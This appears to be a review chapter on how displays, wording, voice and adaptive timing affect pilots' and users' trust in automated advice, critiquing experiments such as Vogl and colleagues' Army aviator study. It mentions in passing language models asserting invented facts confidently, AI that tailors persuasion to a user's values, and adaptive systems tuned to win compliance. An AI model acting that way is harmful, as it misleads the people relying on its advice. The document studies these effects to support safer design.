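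The length of an answer can also affect how certain it seems. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read explanations from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. A long explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a modest confidence figure shown beside it.

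Showing people what to check may work better than showing them how uncertain each part is. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long answers and mark what they doubted, which included single words, whole passages and conflicts between sentences. One reader asked how astronomers could have "first detected" something in 1968 if, according to an earlier sentence, they had already observed it in 1054. Shading uncertain words can easily miss such a conflict, since each sentence may look plausible alone.

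Mei and colleagues then built a program that turns uncertain content into a ranked list of things to inspect, each with an explanation and suggested responses. They tested it with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking. Compared with people using ordinary confidence cues, those using the program checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and had a lower workload. The study was small, and it compared complete interfaces, so the explanations may have mattered more than the ranking. In a diversion, the same approach might reduce a paragraph of advice to one line: "Check first: is runway 27 open? The latest notice is from 06:00."

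## Wording, voice and layout

An interface could show the line "Check first: is runway 27 open?" as plain text or in a red box, or a friendly synthetic voice with a name could read it aloud. Pilots may treat the same facts differently in each case. Some choices of form help people tell good advice from bad, while others only make the system seem more capable or pleasant.

### Two human-sounding voices, one of them useful

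*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports the experiment that separates these effects most clearly. The 93 students in the final sample looked through a simulated submarine periscope and identified 96 ships by type and heading. A program called SAM, which was right half the time, announced its answer for each ship, and the student either accepted it or entered a different one.

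One group heard SAM speak in a monotone. A second group heard its voice rise and fall at random, so it sometimes sounded like a question and sometimes like a statement. The third group heard its voice rise only on the part of the answer that was wrong.

| Group average | Monotone | Random inflection | Inflection that marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated human-likeness | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Trust questionnaire | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
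| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |

Random inflection made SAM seem more human but did not improve sensitivity (d′), whereas inflection that marked errors more than doubled it. Scores on the trust questionnaire barely differed between the two voices, and Carter and colleagues call the evidence for a difference negligible.

SAM's errors were also predictable without the voice. According to the paper's reliability figures, it was right about every ship in clear weather and every nearby ship in haze, and wrong about all the others. All the students had heard beforehand that SAM struggled in haze and fog, especially at long range, and they got feedback after every ship. A student with the monotone voice could therefore have worked out when to refuse. The third group got much the same information in a form they could use immediately.

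The improvement is unrealistically large, though. The experimenters knew the right answers, so SAM's tone was never misleading. A real planner sometimes assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, and a pilot who has learned to listen for a rising tone might then accept the error more readily. Carter and colleagues also didn't test the same signal as a light or a word on the screen, so we can't tell whether a voice was the best way to send it.

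### Names, faces and friendliness

The same experiment showed half the students SAM as a bare camera lens and the other half SAM as a humanoid robot, whose face online workers had picked from ten as the most competent and trustworthy. Trust averaged 4.93 with both, and d′ hardly differed (2.87 with the lens, 3.06 with the robot). But the students rated the two as equally human-like, so this was a weak test of human likeness. When 17 other people saw both pictures, they rated the robot as far more human. An operator normally sees only one version of a display, so designers who choose a face by comparing candidates side by side may overestimate how much the face matters.

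Carter and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Yee and others of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005. Adding a human-like face explained about 2% of the variation in trust, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Later studies conflict. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had human-like features, and a robot study in which human likeness was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. But Carter and colleagues report that experiments with a bomb disposal robot, a pothole-spotting drone and an industrial robot found no effect on behaviour. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley had people diagnose an imaginary nuclear reactor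 with an automated aid. Simple human-like touches did not make the aid seem more human or more trustworthy.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, which involved 2,400 people in six countries and a language model that, unlike those systems, could hold a conversation. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed and expressed warmth. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual tone. People found the first version more human and wrote more to it. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real incentives, and the average was practically the same for both versions. The researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

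The study suggests that the friendlier chatbot didn't raise trust because people found it no more competent. The averages may hide opposite reactions, since the human-like design raised self-reported trust among Brazilians and one version of it lowered trust among Japanese participants, though the samples for each country were small. The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, and participants had no advice to accept or refuse. The study is therefore good evidence that warmth doesn't automatically create trust, but weak evidence about trust in a cockpit.

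In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted things like a person's income with help from AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. Presenting a panel of three advisers in a more human way made them seem more useful in some of the tasks but did not change people's performance on average. Agreement within the panel mattered more. When the advisers all agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to go along. Each adviser was a small model trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be. An aircraft display showing "3 of 3 models agree" would have the same weakness if the three models shared one weather feed.

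### First-person, assertive and tailored wording

An interface can display "Recommended: Northfield" instead of "I recommend Northfield" without losing information. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), a survey of ways to make generated text less human-like, lists a 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which the word "I" increased trust in some contexts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns about applying verbs such as "know" and "understand" to AI systems, but notes that the connection between human likeness and trust isn't straightforward. On this evidence, removing "I" is an easy precaution with a small and uncertain benefit.

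Assertiveness seems to matter more. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that language models can state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the resulting danger with a simple product:

overreliance risk = share of emphatic answers that people rely on × share of emphatic answers that are wrong

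When answers to hard geography questions contained an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain", bilingual speakers relied on them between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. In the language with the highest reliance, about 15% of GPT-4o's emphatic answers to a separate set of exam questions were wrong. If people rely on wrong emphatic answers as often as on right ones, the chance that an emphatic answer is wrong and the person relies on it is 0.79 × 0.15, or about 12%. The differences between languages are a reason to test wording with crews who have different first languages, since a phrase that sounds cautious to one pilot may sound certain to another.

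People don't necessarily learn from experience to discount a confident manner. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with a language model. Participants who never learned the right answers found a model that was always wrong as persuasive as one that was always right. Participants learned to tell the difference only when they got explicit feedback, which a crew diverting a flight rarely gets.

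A system can also adapt its wording to the person. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people ranked three similar pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. Matching the AI's style to the user's personality did not reliably change the rankings, but framing the same evidence around the user's circumstances and values did. With this framing, the share of people who reconsidered rose from 35% to 59%. They noticed the influence but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

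No ranking was objectively right, so this was persuasion and not necessarily misuse. Ranking diversion airports also depends partly on judgment. If the planner had data showing that a captain cared about getting passengers home, it could emphasize the onward flights from its top-ranked airport and give less detail about the crosswind. Every statement might be true, and a trust questionnaire would not reveal the problem. Presenting the facts in the same order for every captain and airport removes most of this danger.

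### Speech, and how much of it

Pilots can hear spoken messages while watching the runway, but the messages compete with air traffic control and can't be reread. More speech can be a burden even when each message is useful. In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) had 45 people, standing in for the crew of a naval patrol aircraft, run a fishing game with five drones that gave verbal reports. If a drone couldn't drop its line, it reported "Error" at the lowest level of detail, "Error, Deployment" at the middle level and "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait" at the highest.

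Only the longest message states what the player needs to fix. But adding detail did not improve performance or situation awareness, and it raised workload until participants felt overwhelmed. The extra detail may have been useful from one drone but too much from five. Speaking the cause and leaving the rest on the screen might work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

Most drivers in *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), a Virginia Tech thesis, preferred an in-car agent that offered information unprompted to one that waited for a question, saying it conveyed intelligence and competence. The 27 drivers used a simulator of a car that drives itself but may ask them to take over, and some had an agent that was often unreliable. Offering information unprompted doesn't make it more accurate, so this design could lead drivers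 to trust an unreliable agent more than they should.

In a second experiment in the thesis, 53 drivers received one of three amounts of information. Those who received the middle amount had more trust, lower workload and better situation awareness, but only when the agent was reliable. Drivers were also slower to take over after using the reliable agent, which may be a sign of complacency. A team that tuned the amount of speech with a faultless prototype would therefore find the best setting only for faultless conditions.

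### The amount of text

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) finds a similar effect on behavior. One group saw an AI's overall advice, while another also saw what the AI concluded from each type of input, plus explanations. With the extra information, people accepted correct advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%).

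When the results are converted to the measures used for the pilots, sensitivity barely changed (d′ rose from about 0.31 to 0.38), while bias went from −0.31 to −0.56. The paper's combined score for appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but accepting the AI's advice more often could raise that score by itself, because these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time. With the 10-to-1 weighting, the weighted error total per 100 decisions rises from about 165 to 179.

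Citations and source links can have the same effect as length. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even though the sources only weakly supported the answers. The airport notice itself, or its sentence about the runway, helps a pilot much more than a citation number showing that a notice exists.

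### Colour, position and the default choice

The separate effects of colour and layout are harder to find because experimenters tend to change them together with the information. Colour can backfire, as the red shading on uncertain words did in Villavicencio's experiment. Position probably matters too. People took longer to decide when a replication of Mercado's experiment moved information below the map. Nuclear crews benefited from information beside components but not from separate displays, though the automation also differed.

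Simple arithmetic is more informative about the choice of default option than the available experiments are. Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, 75 of them right, and the pilot runs out of time to decide on 20. If those 20 are typical, 15 are right and 5 are wrong. The pilot then accepts the 5 wrong ones by default if recommendations are preselected and take effect unless changed, but rejects the 15 right ones by default if accepting requires a button press.

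If the two errors are equally bad, preselection is better (5 against 15, where lower is better). If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as refusing good advice, preselection is worse (50 against 15). If refusing good advice is ten times as bad, as with a terrain warning, preselection is far better (5 against 150). The default should therefore depend on what happens when nobody answers. This calculation leaves out how preselection affects pilots who do have time. Some of them may take the preselected airport as the normal choice and look less hard for a reason to change it.

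### Does the feature change when the system is likely to be wrong?

The test for displayed facts, whether they would look different if the advice were wrong, also works for voice, wording and colour. For a pilot who interprets a feature correctly, its value follows from how often it appears with right and with wrong advice:

odds that the advice is right, given the feature = odds beforehand × (share of right advice with the feature / share of wrong advice with the feature)

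If a planner is right 75% of the time, the odds that a given recommendation is right are 3 to 1. If its voice sounds hesitant for 60% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones, the odds for a hesitant recommendation fall to 3 × 0.1/0.6, or 0.5, which is a 33% chance of being right. The chance for a recommendation without hesitation rises to 87%. The chance stays at 75% if the voice reads everything in the same warm tone or hesitates at random. Any effect such a voice has on how often pilots accept the advice is bias, because the voice carries no information about whether the advice is right.

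A developer can measure this by collecting past recommendations, marking which were right, and counting how often the feature appeared among the right and the wrong ones. For example, *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) compares the length of language models' right and wrong answers to radiology questions. Reliable counts require a reasonable number of wrong recommendations, so the developer may need to plant faults in a simulator.

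Suppose a cockpit display for diversions recommends an airport called Northfield and has the four features below.

| Feature | What happens when the planner is likely to be wrong | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| A calm voice reads out the recommendation | Nothing changes | The voice adds "check crosswind" when crosswind data are missing |
| The text reads "I'm confident Northfield is your best option" | Nothing changes, because a programmer wrote the sentence for every case | "Northfield: lowest estimated risk. Crosswind: not included." |
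| A green border surrounds the first-ranked airport | Nothing changes, because some airport always ranks first | A plain border, with green reserved for items that the software has checked |
| The time of the weather report turns amber after 45 minutes | It changes if the weather is old, but not if the runway has closed | The same, plus the change in weather that would alter the recommendation |

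The first three fail the test, but the designer needn't remove them all. A border helps the pilot find the recommendation among six airports, and a voice is useful when the pilot is looking outside. Neither should suggest that anyone has checked the advice. Green is a poor colour for a border because in a cockpit it usually means that a system is working normally.

A time stamp that turns amber when the weather data is old warns pilots about only some of the planner's errors. If old weather causes a third of those errors, the time stamp will be its normal colour for the other two thirds, and pilots may come to read that colour as approval. A short label such as "Weather age" makes it clearer that the colour refers only to the age of the data.

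### What human-like cues may be good for

Defenders of human-like design can accept the test but object that it ignores speed. People have practised reading faces and voices all their lives, so a human-like signal may take less effort to read than a number. Carter and colleagues describe an experiment in which a cartoon figure shrugged when a partly automated car was uncertain. Drivers responded faster, trusted the car more and calibrated their trust better with the figure. The shrug passes the test because it appeared when the car was likely to need help, whereas a figure that smiled throughout the drive would fail.

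The other common defence is that human likeness softens the loss of trust after an error. Experiments give this some support, but whether it is a benefit depends on why the error happened. Suppose a planner is right 95% of the time when its sensors work and 65% of the time when one has failed. An error is then seven times as likely with a failed sensor (35% against 5%). If sensors fail on one flight in twenty, a single error raises the chance of a failure from 5% to about 27%, and a pilot who keeps trusting the planner will usually be right to do so. If sensors fail on half of all flights, the chance after one error is about 88%, and keeping the same trust is overtrust. An apology in a pleasant voice would sound the same whether or not a sensor had failed, while a message such as "Crosswind sensor failed at 14:10" would let the pilot know that one had.

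## When to show information and who decides the handoff

A message such as "Crosswind sensor failed at 14:10" helps a pilot choosing a runway but distracts one dealing with an engine fire. Designers can time such information in four main ways, each with its own weakness.

| Timing | Example in a diversion planner | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible | The age of the weather report appears beside every recommendation | It takes up space, and pilots stop reading it |
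| On request | The full weather report is behind a button | A pilot who suspects nothing has no reason to press the button |
| Tied to a phase | Crosswind details appear when the approach begins | Emergencies don't follow the planned phases |
| Adjusted to the person | Software hides the reasons when the pilot seems overloaded | The software may misjudge the pilot |

Designers can also combine them. Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, 25 of them wrong, and pilots open the details for 60 without knowing which are doubtful. On average, they will see the evidence against 15 of the wrong ones. Now suppose an amber mark appears on 20 of the wrong recommendations and 15 of the right ones. If pilots open every marked recommendation and 40% of the others, they will open 61 and see the evidence against 22 of the wrong ones on average. They catch more with almost the same effort because the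 marked recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

Pilots sometimes ask for information tied to a phase. Taylor showed pilots a head-mounted display for a simulated dogfight that indicated whether their aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position. They found the indicator useful, but some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. That would save space on a crowded display, but it would also hide a gradual slide from offensive to neutral. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to both the operational risk and the operator's state. This proposal is a framework rather than an experimental result.

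### Twenty-four Army aviators and a workload panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, report a US Army experiment on both what a display shows and who decides when the automation takes over. The 24 participants were rated Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They worked on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks:

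- pressing a button within five seconds when one of four lights came on
- listening for their call sign and setting the radio as instructed
- keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- switching pumps to hold two fuel tanks near a set level

Software could take over any of these tasks. It based its decisions on a model that scored the workload of each of 192 combinations of task demands. The model used the simulation's script instead of measuring the aviator's own state, and the script also let it project workload five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal would help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back.

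With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the software made the change, and the aviator could not prevent or reverse it.

The transparent display added a panel with a graph of the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff. The panel also let aviators adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions. Vogl and colleagues don't describe any information on the panel about how well the automation was doing a task. The opaque display kept only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations, in varying order.

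Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and lowered comprehension and projection, the second and third levels of situation awareness. Here η² is roughly the share of variation the display accounts for, after setting aside differences between individuals. They also conclude that voluntary handoffs raised trust (p = .002, η² = .34), while transparency had no significant effect on it (p = .098). They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default, and transparency only on request or in quieter phases.

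### The averages don't match the conclusions

The table below gives some of the study's averages. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of several measures for their analysis, but the table shows those measures in their original direction.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
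| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for the lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for the radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

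The aviators did not report a higher workload with the transparent display, either during the task or afterwards, and heart and pupil measurements showed no significant difference. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the score for the lights differed significantly between displays. Vogl and colleagues write that both were worse with the transparent display, but their averages show that both were better. They had reversed these scores so that a higher number meant more workload, and they may have misread −0.62 as better than −0.83, though the table could also contain a mistake.

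The p-value of .002 means that the displays made some difference, but only the individual measures can show whether it was good or bad. Vogl and colleagues first condensed the ten measures into seven composites, and the sign of such a composite is arbitrary. The degrees of freedom they report (1 and 23) suggest that the test then used a single combined number for each condition.

Projection has the same problem. Average projection scores were much higher with the transparent display, and a separate analysis that tried to identify which display people had used from their scores agrees with the averages. The study's conclusion also lists "supporting projection" as a benefit of transparency. The evidence on comprehension, however, is consistent. Comprehension was lower with the panel (p = .006), mainly when handoffs were forced.

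The panel may also have drawn attention away from the tasks. Aviators looked back at the tracking task less often when the panel was visible (an average of 2.9 on the study's measure, compared with 3.6), and the same was true of the fuel task. Their tracking scores hardly changed in the simulation, but looking back less often might do more harm in an aircraft.

### Should displays be opaque by default?

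Even if every result in the study turned out to favour the opaque display, the advice would apply to few of the systems pilots use. The study's software managed pilots' workload by offering to take over tasks. It did not recommend an airport or a route, so pilots had no recommendations that the display could help them judge.

Vogl and colleagues set the automation's performance at 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking, about the level of a novice or slightly better, and aviators heard static when it tuned the radio wrongly. But its performance was the same in all conditions, and Vogl and colleagues did not report whether aviators noticed its errors or took a task back because of them. The study therefore can't show whether hiding information makes people accept more mistakes, and an opaque display could do very well in such an experiment but still be dangerous in a diversion.

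The recommendations to offer transparency on request and to change the display with the phase of flight also go beyond the data, because the panel was either visible for the whole ten minutes or absent. Vogl and colleagues suggest the opaque display for the busiest phases, such as flying very low or in poor visibility, but those are also when pilots have the least time to recover from wrong advice. A display can drop most explanations then and still show the one fact that would make the advice unsafe.

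Other experiments found that transparency added no workload. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, none of the six papers on responding to proposals found a change, and Gegoff's participants reported slightly less workload with the fuller display. The difference probably depends on whether the information replaces work the person would otherwise have to do. Gegoff's participants had to decide which vehicle was better, and the display showed them calculations they would otherwise have had to attempt themselves. A pilot can run the fuel pumps without knowing why the software classed her as busy, so the workload graph only gives her more to look at.

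The number of competing tasks probably matters too. Someone choosing between two vehicles can look at the explanation without neglecting anything, whereas the aviators always had a circle drifting off its target. Bond's participants, who had to listen to five drones, also found extra detail a burden. No experiment has varied both factors together, so this explanation is likely but not established.

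### Voluntary and forced handoffs

The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger than the case for opaque displays, but it rests on where aviators looked rather than on the trust result. Aviators' trust ratings barely differed between conditions. The significant result came from combining the ratings with measures of behaviour, and only one of the individual measures differed significantly. When handoffs were forced, 18–33% of the time aviators spent looking at the fuel task was while it was automated, compared with 12–14% when handoffs were voluntary.

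Vogl and colleagues treat less looking as more trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation reached only 80% on that task. The amount of looking may also depend on how long the fuel task was automated, because aviators who hand over a task for less time have less opportunity to watch the automation do it. They controlled that time only in the voluntary condition.

Voluntary handoffs brought a large improvement in radio work. Scores averaged 69 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones, perhaps because a task that changes hands halfway through a radio message is hard to pick up again. Comprehension was also higher, but one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who flipped the switches themselves would remember that better. Perception, the most basic level of situation awareness, was somewhat lower with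 voluntary handoffs.

The forced condition also gave aviators less control than most real systems do. An autopilot that engages by itself usually has a disconnect button, but these aviators could not take a task back. The experiment therefore compared consent with having no control. A system that acts first and lets the pilot cancel immediately might have done much better.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pools 35 studies of automation that changes its role during a task. On average, it reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35, compared with fixed automation or manual control. These figures are approximate, and some of the benefit may come from having automation at all. Johnson also describes experiments in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the changes. When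 the system intervened because their performance had slipped, they sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

A pilot who has lost consciousness can't consent to a handoff, and asking for consent may take too long if the aircraft is about to hit a mountain. Vogl and colleagues accept forced handoffs for emergencies such as collision avoidance, if the system explains itself and gives the pilot a quick way to resume control. A middle option is for the system to ask first and act if nobody answers. Whether it should act depends on the same possible harms as with the preselected airport. If the pilot doesn't answer, the system should climb away from terrain, but it probably shouldn't change the destination.

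### Warning people who seem to overtrust

Okamura and Yamada's program times information by monitoring the person's choices and interrupting when it detects a problem. They argue that overtrust can maintain itself because people revise their opinion of a system only when they get new evidence, which they may not get until they change their behaviour.

In the pothole experiment, the program displayed a cue each time it flagged overtrust, which took a repeated choice of automatic inspection in bad weather. It could respond to undertrust in the same way, but the experiment tested only overtrust. The 116 participants either received no cue or one of four:

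- a red warning triangle
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz
- a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea"
- a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state

A gauge on the screen showed everyone the current reliability of the automatic inspection. People who overtrusted the drone and received no cue did not change their behaviour when the gauge dropped. The cues significantly affected people's choices, and one of the four groups had a significantly higher sensitivity (d′) than the group without cues. Taylor summarises this as showing that any cue improves calibration, which is more than the sensitivity result supports.

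The finding is a good argument against relying on a permanent gauge alone. A cue beside the button the person has just pressed is harder to overlook and clearly relates to the choice. But Okamura and Yamada did not include a group that saw the same cue whenever the weather worsened, regardless of what participants had chosen. Such a group could have shown whether the program needed to infer trust at all, or whether a well-placed weather warning would have worked as well.

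A program that waits for a pattern also gives no cue after the first bad choice. Choosing automatic inspection in bad weather lowers the chance of a correct result from about 75% to 50% each time. Over 30 checkpoints, missing the first bad choice is a small drawback compared with the benefit of fewer unnecessary warnings. But a crew diverting with a sick passenger may make only one bad choice, so a program that waits for a second would never help them.

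### A controller that adjusts transparency

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that chooses how much information to show before each decision. Participants searched buildings, half of which contained gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but participants lost another 20 seconds if gunmen were there. Searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds.

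The robot could report at three levels of transparency. The lowest showed its finding and recommendation, the middle one added a bar showing the level of danger it had sensed, and the highest also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

The controller works in four steps:

1. It keeps a running estimate of two things that it can't observe, whether the person's trust is high or low and whether their workload is high or low. These are the model's hidden states.
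2. After each decision, it updates the estimate from two observations, whether the person followed the recommendation and how long they took.
3. It predicts how each level of transparency would change trust and workload, given what the robot is recommending and whether its last recommendation was right.
4. It picks the level with the best expected reward over the coming decisions.

Data from 196 online participants supplied the probabilities. According to the model, a person with high trust follows the recommendation 98% of the time, and a person with low trust refuses it more than 99% of the time. Suppose the controller thinks there is an 87% chance that trust is high, and the person then refuses. The new estimate follows from Bayes' rule:

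0.87 × 0.02 / (0.87 × 0.02 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 0.12

In this model, a single refusal cuts the estimated chance of high trust from 87% to about 12%, so "trust" here means almost the same thing as compliance.

The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of expected search time and decision time. When the robot recommends light armour, the expected search time is 9 seconds if the person follows the recommendation (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23) and 7 seconds if they refuse it. When it recommends heavy armour, the expected search time is 7 seconds if they follow the recommendation and 17 if they refuse it. Without further information, people should therefore always wear heavy armour, even though the robot is usually right. The controller therefore aims for lower trust when the robot recommends light armour and higher trust when it recommends heavy armour.

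Akash and colleagues tried three weightings with new participants, 100 in one experiment and 97 in another. When the weighting counted a second of searching the same as a second of deciding, the controller never showed the thermal images and mostly used the middle level. The other two weightings counted searching about 10 and 19 times as heavily, and the controller showed the images when it estimated that trust was almost certainly high.

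Showing the images every time gave the best decisions but took the longest, while showing less was faster but led to more mistakes. All three adaptive versions fell between those extremes, and none beat the fixed displays on both speed and accuracy. The version with the middle weighting gave better decisions than always showing the danger bar, but took longer. The controller lets a designer choose a balance between speed and accuracy. Showing the images on a random half of the decisions would also give a result in between, but the experiments did not compare the adaptive displays with that approach.

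The reward formula may explain why the controller did no better. It assumes that a person with high trust is equally likely to follow right and wrong recommendations, whatever the display shows. In signal detection terms, the model includes response bias but not sensitivity. Thermal images help mainly by letting people see a gunman the robot missed, and the controller cannot account for this benefit. A simpler rule, such as showing the images whenever the robot recommends light armour, would provide the evidence when an error could do the most harm, without estimating trust.

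### What can go wrong with an adaptive display

The system can misjudge a person's trust or workload. Akash's model records low trust when a participant refuses bad advice because the images reveal a gunman, even though that participant is using the system well. It also treats a long response time as high workload, although the person may be thinking carefully about a risky choice. If software then removed detail to reduce the supposed overload, it would take away evidence the person was using.

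Even an accurate detector makes many such mistakes when the condition is rare. Suppose a pilot is overloaded 5% of the time, and a system recognises 90% of those moments but wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 moments, it would flag 45 of the 50 when the pilot is overloaded and 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of its changes to the display would be unnecessary.

A changing display also makes missing information ambiguous. If no crosswind warning appears, the pilot can't tell whether the crosswind is harmless or the software has hidden the warning because she seems busy. Keeping a fixed place for each important item and displaying a note such as "2 items hidden" would remove some of the doubt. The software probably shouldn't hide safety limits.

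Frequent changes can also do harm. Johnson describes a study in which people came to distrust automation that changed modes too often or without a clear reason. People may also fail to take over because they expect the system to adapt again. Akash and colleagues fitted their model only to data from fixed displays, so it leaves out any effect of the display changing between decisions. Taylor found that the dogfight software revised its assessment many times within a second, and concluded that the display has to slow such changes to a speed people can follow. But slowing them also delays real warnings, by two seconds if a new assessment must last that long before it appears.

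Designers might tune an adaptive system to get compliance. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people work with an image classifier that prompted them for help when its confidence was low. In the first of two rounds, it did so whenever its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold dropped by 5 points each time the person ignored a prompt and rose by 5 each time the person stepped in without one.

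Warmsley and colleagues compared two versions of the classifier, both right 80% of the time. The version that was better at detecting its own errors received about 34% higher trust ratings in that round, and the researchers report that team performance improved by about 5% overall. Some of the extra trust may be deserved, since a machine that detects its own errors is more useful. But each round had only eight participants, and the paper presents low trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

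Under the threshold rule, this goal could cause trouble in a cockpit. If a busy pilot ignored five requests in a row, the threshold would fall from 50% to 25%, and the system would stop asking for help with answers it considered only 30% likely to be right. It would record fewer refusals, but only because it asked less often. A safer rule would base the threshold on how serious each kind of mistake would be, and let the pilot's behaviour change only how prominently the request appears.

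## Making wrong advice easy to catch

Whatever a display shows and whenever it shows it, the pilot still has to decide whether to check a recommendation. Checking is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a planner recommends an airport for a passenger who is ill but stable. The recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, and going to the wrong airport would waste 20 minutes (1,200 seconds). If checking the source data catches 60% of errors, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,200 = 36 seconds. The pilot should therefore check every time if one click opens the relevant lines of the weather and airport notices and they take 6 seconds to read, but not if the information is spread over four menus that take 48 seconds to open and read.

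| Chance of an error | Average saving from a check | Four menus (48 s) | One click (6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 s | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 5% | 36 s | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1% | 7 s | Not worthwhile | Barely worthwhile |

As a planner improves, pilots find fewer errors per check, so they will sensibly stop checking unless checks take less effort. The airline pilots in Sadler's study checked less once they could see the chance of success, and they may have been roughly weighing the effort of a check against the chance of finding an error.

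Checks can also lead pilots to refuse good advice. If this happens in one of every 50 checks of good advice, and each refusal wastes 5 minutes, the average saving at a 5% error rate falls from 36 seconds to about 30. At a 1% error rate, the saving is only about 1 second, so even one click takes more time than it saves.

If an error could kill people, a pilot with enough time should open all four menus to check the recommendation. But pilots act on their own estimate of the risk that it is wrong, and a pilot who has seen fifty good recommendations in a row may think that risk is near zero. A confidence label can raise the estimate for doubtful recommendations, and easier access to the data reduces the effort of every check.

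### Same information, less effort

People seem to respond to how much effort it takes to check an AI's advice. For *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five online experiments in which 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

In small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's path on the maze had no clear effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit. In 50-by-50 mazes, which are hard to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the drawn path. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") contained the same information but worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because it took so much effort to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was raised from 1 cent to 50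 cents per maze, as the formula predicts.

When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In one version, the path turned blue from the wall onward, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong exits. Each person was shown only about three wrong exits, so the true acceptance rate may be somewhat above zero.

The blue line would be hard to copy in a real planner. If the software has data showing that a runway is closed, it should drop the airport instead of marking the mistake. A mark makes more sense when the software detects a conflict it can't resolve, such as two weather reports that give different visibilities.

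### Source data beside the advice

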